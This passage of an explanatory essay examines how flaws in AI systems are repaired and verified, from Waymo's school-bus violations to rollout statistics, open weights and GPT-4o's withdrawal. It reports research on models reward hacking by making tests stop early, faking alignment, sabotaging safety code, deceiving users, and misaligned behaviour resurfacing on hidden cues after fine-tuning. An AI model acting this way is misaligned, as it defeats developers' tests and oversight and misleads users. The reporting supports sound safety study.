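Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If true, that is much better evidence than anything Waymo offered in December. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the winter rate of about one citation a week, Austin alone would have issued about 20. Even at a quarter of that rate, the chance of no citations would be below 1%.

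That calculation assumes that the cameras kept working and the cars met school buses as often as before. A route planner that avoids schools at the start and end of the day would also reduce citations. Outside Austin, a car can pass a bus illegally without anybody recording it. The claim is Waymo's own, so the regulator still has to check it against the company's records.

Waymo compares better with human drivers than the headlines suggest. Austin saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it fitted the cameras in 2024, and it now sees a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News. Hafezizadeh attributed the fall of roughly a third to fewer repeat offenders, so fines deterred some drivers from doing it again. Nobody can compare the two groups' failure rates without knowing how many stopped buses each encountered. Still, if Waymo's citations really have stopped, repeated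 changes to one fleet ended the violations within months, which fining drivers individually has not done.

This case supports both optimism and scepticism about fixing every car at once. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, and when the updated cars kept passing school buses, it could investigate further and change every car again. But anyone who relied on its November statement that the problem was fixed would have been wrong for at least two months, while children were getting on and off those buses.

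### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Waymo's engineers could look for a faulty step in a driving program, but experiments on language models give more direct evidence about repairing behaviour that comes from training. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could repair ten alignment failures. These are ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

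For each failure, an automated researcher built on Anthropic's Claude proposed training data and a training method, applied them to a target model, measured the result and used it to choose what to try next. It had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at once while largely preserving the model's general ability, so a repair that made the model refuse every question would not have counted as a success.

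The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then tested those methods in settings that the automated researcher had not used to develop them. They used a held-out benchmark and Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also tested the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. The improvements carried over in each setting.

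The main measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. The gap is the difference between the model's original score and a perfect one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. If a model originally deceived people in 40% of the test cases, closing 85% of the gap would reduce that to 6%, and closing 20% would reduce it to 32%. The reduction to 6% is a large improvement, but a model that still deceives people in 6% of such cases is not repaired in any ordinary sense.

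The comparison with people was uneven. The 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method and only one attempt, while the automated researchers could see their scores and try again. Some of the automated researchers' advantage must come from these repeated attempts, and the experiment does not show how the humans would have done with the same number. But giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas to start from did not improve their results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, suggests that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers for this kind of work.

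The word "well-characterized" in that title is an important qualification. The experiment began after somebody had noticed each failure, defined it and built a test for it, and those steps may be most of the work for a new flaw. Faster repair also does nothing about the failures that happen before anyone notices the flaw.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to distrust automated repair where good tests are missing. It concentrates on honest research that looks convincing but contains a serious error. It sets aside deliberate sabotage by the AI researcher and cases where researchers know they have failed to find a solution. Much alignment research involves judgements with no clear right answer, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. People find those judgements hard to supervise, so the same error can get past both the AI and the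 people checking it, who then release a flawed model with false confidence.

The argument and the experiment are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, where an automated researcher is least likely to fool anyone. The danger grows when developers treat a deception benchmark as if it measured everything they mean by deception.

### Better in conversation, still bad at work

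Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) shows how a repair can pass one kind of test and fail another. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a working program might make the test software stop early and report success. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks could work.

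The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. It cooperated with malicious requests, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

They then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to the kind of request people type into a chatbot. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks, where it used tools to complete a job. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked, and would have missed the misbehaviour in the setting where a model can do more damage.

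Other repairs did better. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. The most surprising repair was to change the instructions during training. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to connect cheating with being the sort of system that breaks rules. This repair addressed the cause more directly than the ordinary safety training did. However, the researchers knew where to look because they had set up the conditions for the cheating, and a developer who first discovers the sabotage in a finished model would not have that knowledge.

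### What a convincing check needs

A developer who has repaired a model should first test it on cases that were not used in the repair, because a model that passes the old cases may only have learned those cases. Retesting on new cases also guards against luck. Suppose engineers try 50 repairs, none of which has any effect, on a model that fails 20% of the time, and test each repair on a fresh draw of 400 questions. Chance typically moves each result by about two percentage points, so the best of the 50 will show a failure rate of around 15.5%. The engineers would believe they had prevented more than a fifth of the failures, but on another 400 questions the rate would go back to about 20%.

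The new test cases have to differ from the old ones in substance. Rewording a complaint about maternity leave, for example, does not test whether the screening model now ignores other employment gaps. In Waymo's case, a useful set would have included cars that never stopped, incidents from before the August release, and buses that other drivers were overtaking.

Those cases should also come from real conditions of use. Four hours in a parking lot, without impatient traffic, is unlikely to reproduce the confusion of 12 January, when the car stopped correctly and a remote assistant told it to continue. For a language model, real conditions include long conversations, customers' own system prompts, and any tools the model can use. Preferably, the test should be run by people who didn't make the repair, since a team tends to test for the cause it believes it has removed.

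The number of trials matters as much as their realism. Suppose Waymo's two cars met a bus 100 times during the joint test and still had a 1-in-100 chance of failing each time. They would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If the chance of failing each time were 1 in 1,000, they would have a 90% chance of finishing without one.

To show that a failure rate has fallen, a developer has to compare counts from before and after the repair. If there were X failures before it and Y in an equally large number of decisions afterwards, chance typically shifts the difference between X and Y by about √(X + Y). A common standard is that the difference should be at least twice that. If the repair halves the rate, Y is about X/2, so X/2 must be at least 2√(1.5X), which means X must be at least 24. With 24 earlier failures, a repair that really halves the rate would meet the standard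 only about half the time, so the developer needs about twice as many to have a good chance of showing the improvement. Austin's counts, 19 violations before the update and five over a shorter period after it, were too small to show whether the update had lowered the rate.

A repair that eliminates nearly all failures can be confirmed from far fewer observed failures than one that makes a smaller improvement. But the rarer the flaw, the more decisions it takes to produce even a handful of failures.

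Counts can also mislead if reporting changes. If a repair halves the failure rate and publicity doubles the chance that a failure leads to a report, the number of reports stays the same and the repair looks useless. It is also common for a repair to look more effective than it was, because developers tend to start repairs after an unusually bad few weeks, when the failure rate would often have fallen somewhat anyway.

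A staged rollout can avoid both problems, because for a few days some copies have the repair and others do not. Both groups face the same traffic, season and publicity, so a difference between them is probably due to the repair. Waymo's rollout lasted 12 days, which was too short to produce many violations in either group. A developer with millions of conversations a day could learn a great deal in that time, though some users would have the flawed version a little longer.

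In a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the necessary evidence. It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn the number of violations into a failure rate. It also asked which software version was running in each incident, which would show whether the car had received the update. Other questions covered the role of the remote assistants, the tests Waymo had run and what each test had found. Refusing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

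## Checking what else the update changed

A repair can pass every test for the flaw it was meant to fix and still make the model worse at something else. In ordinary software, engineers limit this risk by keeping functions separate, so that a change to the invoicing code doesn't affect the login page. A language model isn't divided this way, because largely the same weights produce its answers about tax forms, chest pains and job applicants.

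Fine-tuning adjusts many of those weights at once, based only on the training examples. Most answers to other questions stay the same because the model scored them above the alternatives by a wide margin, but where two answers were nearly tied, a small shift can reverse their order. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image recognition, adds that when the margins between categories shrink, even confident correct answers can become wrong. If engineers fine-tune the screening model on résumés with employment gaps, they may also change how it rates applicants with foreign degrees, and they won't know unless they test for it.

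### Right answers that turn wrong

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. Suppose the screening model assesses 100,000 applicants a day and gets 90,000 of them right. An update corrects 7,000 of the 10,000 errors and introduces 4,000 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 4,000 people a day now get a wrong decision that the old version would have got right. If most of them are older applicants, the update has shifted much of the unfairness on to a different group.

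The change in a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many right answers an update has spoiled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Moving from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, by 8.2 percentage points. The new version corrected 520 answers but lost 274 of the 999 that had been right. The same update raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 9.2 points, but lost only 45 of 1,075 right answers. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points, although 277 of 951 right answers became wrong.

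Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen2 got only a third of the MMLU-Pro questions right and the models had to answer without reasoning first. To account for luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version 2,000 questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The new version did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Cacioli notes that, for Qwen, shuffling the version labels could produce as many reliably worse results. But shuffling the labels turns improvements into losses, so this does not suggest that the answers stayed the same. On half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten rose or fell by at least nine.

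The losses were also concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen3 did worse in law, so someone who switched to Qwen3 for legal questions would have got worse answers despite its better score. Cacioli also checked the usual method of asking each question once, using the Llama models. About a quarter of the changes this method flagged were noise, and it missed 42% of the reliable ones. Asking each question three times would have made the comparison much more dependable with little extra work.

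A developer could keep the old version for questions the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this caught 40% of the negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, but it also lost some of the new model's right answers. Only one trial showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Rolling back completely can also lose right answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that judge search results and found that undoing a successful upgrade could turn more correct judgements into wrong ones than the upgrade had.

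The evidence on large commercial models is thinner. Cacioli cites Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude models, in which Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every check, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security check. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the service, but a single repeat is not enough to distinguish that from the model's ordinary randomness.

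### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can change a model's conduct as well as its accuracy. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material caused the effect. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write faulty code, as well as on the code itself.

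Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that code was not essential. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, which makes training data harder to check because reviewers tend to miss subtle errors.

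How often the effect appears depends on the model, the data and the grading. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misaligned answers in 16.67% to 35% of cases. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a rate above 40% in OLMo 3, a small model that had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training. The effect nearly vanished when *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. Only one of its six models showed a clear effect, at 18%.

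All these experimenters chose bad examples deliberately, whereas a developer repairing a model would try to choose good ones, so the results don't predict that an ordinary repair will turn a model malicious. But they do give developers more reason to check repair data carefully. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on health advice caused some misalignment when a quarter of the examples were wrong, while fine-tuning on code did so only when three-quarters were insecure. They also found that a few steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text left GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned.

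Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues broke a model's internal activity into separate features and found one that responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in its initial training, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the kind who would give such advice and who behaves badly in other ways too.

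Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. Before training, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the bad examples in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the bad examples tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, roughly halved the misalignment. Other researchers had reported that one internal direction carries misalignment in models trained on different data. Li and colleagues found such a direction in a model trained on code, but removing it from a model trained on medical advice made that model worse.

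The dispute affects where a developer should look for damage. If Li and colleagues are right, the developer can identify in advance the requests closest to its repair examples and test those hardest. Their evidence has weaknesses, since they kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and their AI grader's scores agreed only moderately with human ones. Wang and colleagues propose watching the internal feature instead. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. But they knew which misbehaviour to look for, unlike a developer checking a routine update.

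Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code with 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, left 0.5% misaligned. Such low rates may not mean the fault is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there. The last had worked well in Anthropic's cheating experiment. All three could produce a model that passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to guess beforehand.

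### Three changes to Claude Code

A developer can cause a regression without changing the weights. In the spring of 2026 users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | Began | Ended | What users got |
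|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for speed | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | A forgetful, repetitive Claude, because a bug kept deleting it |
| A limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The third change was a two-sentence instruction in the system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic tested the wording for several weeks, found no regressions and released it. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the limits immediately.

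A drop that small is easy to miss even with the right kind of test. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of the questions right and the drop is three percentage points. If each version answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about 1,400 questions for the drop to be twice the difference that chance typically produces. Fewer are needed if both versions answer the same questions. The system prompt that caused this drop had been through weeks of testing, and a developer hurrying to stop some harm is unlikely to test a new prompt for that long.

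The first change was a misjudgement. Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence, but the company thought users would accept that for more speed. The second was an ordinary bug that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

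The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic had faced the same confusion in August 2025, when one of its fixes also exposed a deeper fault. This time it promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent.

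### When the correction is the fault

Google's Gemini model became a well-known example of overcorrection in February 2024. Earlier image generators had tended to draw white people unless the user asked for someone else, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. Gemini then drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. A test using only requests for doctors and teachers would have shown an improvement, so Google also needed to test requests where variety would be wrong.

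In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues measured how often software fixes go wrong. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four operating systems, three of them open-source. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, 39% were incorrect. Many of the people responsible did not know the code well, and 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved before.

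A bad fix has to be fixed in turn, and *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) describes repairs that introduced new regressions. If one fix in five is wrong each time, a fault takes 1.25 fixes on average, and one fault in 25 takes at least three. Nobody has measured this rate for language models. It could be lower, since a developer can run millions of test questions overnight. But the main remedy that Yin and colleagues' findings suggest, giving the repair to someone who understands the code, is not available, because no engineer knows a model's weights the way an experienced programmer knows a file.

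A bad fix is far more dangerous when it can reach every copy at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file meant to help detect new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file crashed the computers that loaded it, and CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those that run Windows, and had disrupted hospitals and airlines.

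Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those already stuck restarting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again ten days later. An AI developer that runs its own service would recover faster, because it can replace the faulty version on its own servers.

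CrowdStrike staged the rollout of its main program, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions didn't cover the small detection files, which had to go out quickly to keep up with attackers. Those files relied on an automatic checker, which had a bug. Earlier files of the same type had worked, which made CrowdStrike too confident in the process. It later staged the release of these files too. AI developers can change system prompts and filters within hours, and they face a similar temptation to test these changes less thoroughly than new weights.

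### How slowly to release a repair

A staged rollout protects users from a bad repair, but it leaves most of them with the old flaw for longer. Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 failures a day, and the developer releases a complete fix to 1% of users for two days, to 10% for two more, and then to everyone. There are 990 failures a day for the first two days and 900 a day for the next two, so the delay allows 3,780 failures that an immediate full release would have prevented.

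Now suppose the update removes the old flaw but introduces a worse one, which would cause 10,000 failures a day if everyone had it. If the developer releases the update to 1% of users and catches the new flaw after two days, it causes 100 failures a day, or 200 over the two days. The old flaw causes another 1,980 among the other 99%, bringing the total to 2,180. Releasing the update to everyone for the same two days would cause 20,000 failures, so the staged release prevents 17,820.

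On these numbers, staging reduces the expected harm only if more than about 17.5% of updates are that bad. That is within the range that Yin and colleagues found for incorrect fixes, but few incorrect fixes do ten times as much damage as the original fault. For a flaw this serious, a developer with good tests might reasonably release the fix to everybody at once. The case for staging depends mostly on rare disasters. If a bad update could cause a million failures a day, staging would be worthwhile even if only one update in 500 were that bad.

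Interim measures reduce the harm done while a repair is tested. If a filter already stops 80% of the old failures, the four-day delay lets through 756 of them instead of 3,780. Staging is then worthwhile if at least about one update in 27 is as bad as the first example. This gives the developer time to test the repair properly, though the filter may also block some harmless requests.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the bad update while only 1% of users have it. A CrowdStrike-style crash would be obvious, but if only one failure in 1,000 leads to a recognised report, as in the earlier detection model, 200 failures have an 18% chance of producing at least one report. The developer therefore has to look for errors by comparing the answers given to the 1% with those given to everyone else. The comparison also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o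 update compared two groups of users, but by how much they liked the answers.

Rare regressions are even harder to detect. Suppose a model makes a billion decisions a day, and an update replaces a flaw that spoils one decision in a million with a new flaw that is equally common. If the update handles 1% of decisions for two days and then 10% for two days, the new flaw causes 220 failures. At the same reporting rate, there is an 80% chance that the developer receives no recognised report before releasing the update to everyone. If the release stayed at 1%, it would take about 2,000 days for 20 reports to come in.

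A developer can learn more from a small first group by choosing people who will report the failures they see. If its members reported one failure in ten, the first two days would yield about two reports. Companies usually start with employees and enthusiasts because they are good at reporting problems, but few of them will talk to the model during a mental health crisis.

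## Reaching every copy

Once a developer has tested an update and finished its staged rollout, everyone who uses the developer's own app has the fix. But customers, resellers or strangers control many other copies of the model. The table sorts these copies by who has to act before they get the new weights. An API, or programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

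| Where the copy runs | Who can change it | When new weights arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | Automatically, in hours or days |
| The API, under a name that always points to the newest version | The developer | Automatically |
| The API, as a pinned version | The customer, until the developer retires that version | When the customer switches, often months later |
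| A cloud reseller | The reseller, sometimes with the developer | On the reseller's schedule |
| A version the customer has fine-tuned | The customer | After the customer fine-tunes the corrected model |
| A phone, car or other device | The manufacturer and often the owner | When the device installs the update, if it ever does |
| Open weights | Whoever holds the file | Only if that person replaces it |

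Some fixes can reach more copies than new weights do. A developer can put a filter in front of every version it hosts, including pinned ones, so the filter may protect customers in the interim if they won't get the full repair for months.

### Pinned versions and resellers

Businesses pin a version because updates cause regressions, and they don't want the answers to change after they have tested their software with one model. Developers therefore give notice before they retire old versions. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. In the earlier example, where copies without the update caused 200 failures a day, a six-month wait would add about 36,000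 failures.

Retiring a flawed version stops its use but doesn't put the corrected version in its place. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that tasks relying on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless users chose a replacement. A shutdown date may not be final for everyone, since OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

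Resellers also set their own retirement dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the retirement date for Opus 4 on the company's data platform, six weeks before Anthropic's date. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft publishes its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, with a separate schedule for fine-tuned versions. Repairs can also arrive at different times. Amazon's customers got one of Anthropic's 2025 fixes two days after Anthropic's own customers did.

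### Fine-tuned versions and devices

A customer's fine-tuned version is built on the old weights, so correcting the original model doesn't correct that version. The customer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model and test the result. From 6 January 2027, even active customers of OpenAI's self-service platform will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs there, although their existing versions will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. A customer who has a flawed version after that date will have to accept the flaw, work around it or give up the customisation.

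Fine-tuning can also undo a safety correction that the customer did receive. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary datasets weakened the safeguards too, though less. GPT-3.5 is an old model and developers now screen training data more carefully, but GPT-4o, a later model, failed in a similar way after fine-tuning on insecure code. A customer who fine-tunes a repaired model therefore has to rerun the developer's safety tests, which many customers will never have seen.

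A model stored on a device isn't fixed until the device downloads the update. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days partly because it owned them all. If a phone's owner rarely connects it to the internet, or its maker no longer supports it, the phone may keep the old model until the phone is thrown away.

### Open weights

If someone finds a flaw in a model whose weights have been published, the developer can take down the original and publish a corrected version. But it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded, which run without any connection to the developer, and it usually doesn't know who has them. By then others have often compressed the model, fine-tuned it or passed it on under a new name. Some of them will install the correction, but anyone who liked what the old version would do has no reason to.

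Nobody counts every AI request, so it is hard to say how much use this affects. The best public figures come from gateways, services that pass programmers' requests to many companies' models. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They accounted for only 14% of spending because they are cheap. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a daily record of 62% on 22 August and warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

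OpenRouter, another gateway, shows a similar rise. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens, put the open-weight share at about a third by late 2025. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 53% of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Many Chinese models have open weights, but not all do, and the 53% figure leaves out open models from other countries.

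Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that many companies bypass OpenRouter and buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large clouds. Gateways also don't count people chatting in ChatGPT, which inflates their estimate of the open-weight share of all AI use. They leave out models running on private machines too, which lowers the estimate. The true share could be far from 56% in either direction, but it is clearly too large to ignore.

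Many customers use open models through hosting companies, so a developer could cover much of the traffic by persuading the biggest hosts to install a correction. The developer would then have to check the result at each host. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied request logs and response times from late 2025 and concluded that the same open-weight model is in practice a different service at each host, with its own variant, capacity and reliability.

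### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users can resist a change even where the developer controls every copy. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's admission, from around the beginning of August 2025, that GPT-4o had at times "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also reports that on 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice and moved existing conversations to the new model. Technically, this was close to the optimists' ideal of fixing every copy at once.

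On 8 August, a day after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a wave of protest by promising to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI had more than one reason for the first withdrawal. Willison says it wanted to spare people from choosing between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* places the withdrawal after public reports of psychotic episodes among users. Even if safety was part of the purpose, OpenAI backed down within 24 hours, and paying users could choose the model for another six months.

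Two studies help explain why people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment in about 27% and practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, in about 13%. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Both studies describe people who joined a protest, and they may not resemble other users. Still, a longer notice period might have addressed part of the complaint.

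OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal of GPT-4o on 29 January and carried it out on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though The Decoder notes that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a new revolt.

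Withdrawing GPT-4o put some users at risk. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and a former family therapist feared that losing it could lead some users to take their own lives. A developer that removes a harmful companion overnight may hurt the people it is trying to protect. Those users may also turn to another flattering chatbot, much as many heavy users of Vioxx went on to take a related drug.

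GPT-4o remained available elsewhere. Business and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Two dated versions are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, more than 17 months after the first withdrawal. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date, half its stated minimum for a generally available model, and gave no reason in its retirement list.

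### The same flaw in other companies' models

A central fix reaches only one company's models. If that company removes a bias against some job applicants, they may still face the same bias at an employer that uses another company's model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the first set, where choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came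 from different companies. This suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand, and the models' deviations from the human ratings were also strongly correlated. In a simulation with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is justified, because competent employers should agree about someone who cannot do the job. But part of it could also come from many employers repeating the same unfair rejection.

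Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge such findings in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, although one of them co-wrote the earlier paper. Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest exam questions without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer, much of the correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But when they analysed only OpenAI's models, their method treated the models' common mistakes as evidence of hard questions, so the models looked independent. The correlation came back as they added other companies' models. They say the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

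Later work finds a smaller overlap that remains after some correction. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models ten sets of questions, five times each, and corrected for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the most agreement possible, pairs whose writing shared the most patterns averaged 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs whose writing shared the fewest. Because the correction uses each model's overall error rate, failures on questions that are hard for all models could still account for some of the overlap.

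People's errors may overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, far below the correlations it found between three companies' models.

None of these studies tested moral failures. The dispute about causes matters less to a rejected applicant than to an engineer, since a rejection does the same damage whether the models learned a bias from similar data or all misjudged an unusual career. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models that seem independent may share vulnerabilities. If a company publishes the test that exposed a flaw, its competitors can run that test on their own models, even though they can't install the company's corrected weights.

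### What European authorities can order

If a company will not correct a model, the European Union's AI Act lets authorities intervene. Article 3 distinguishes withdrawal, which stops the supply of a system to new users, from recall, which means either getting the system back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

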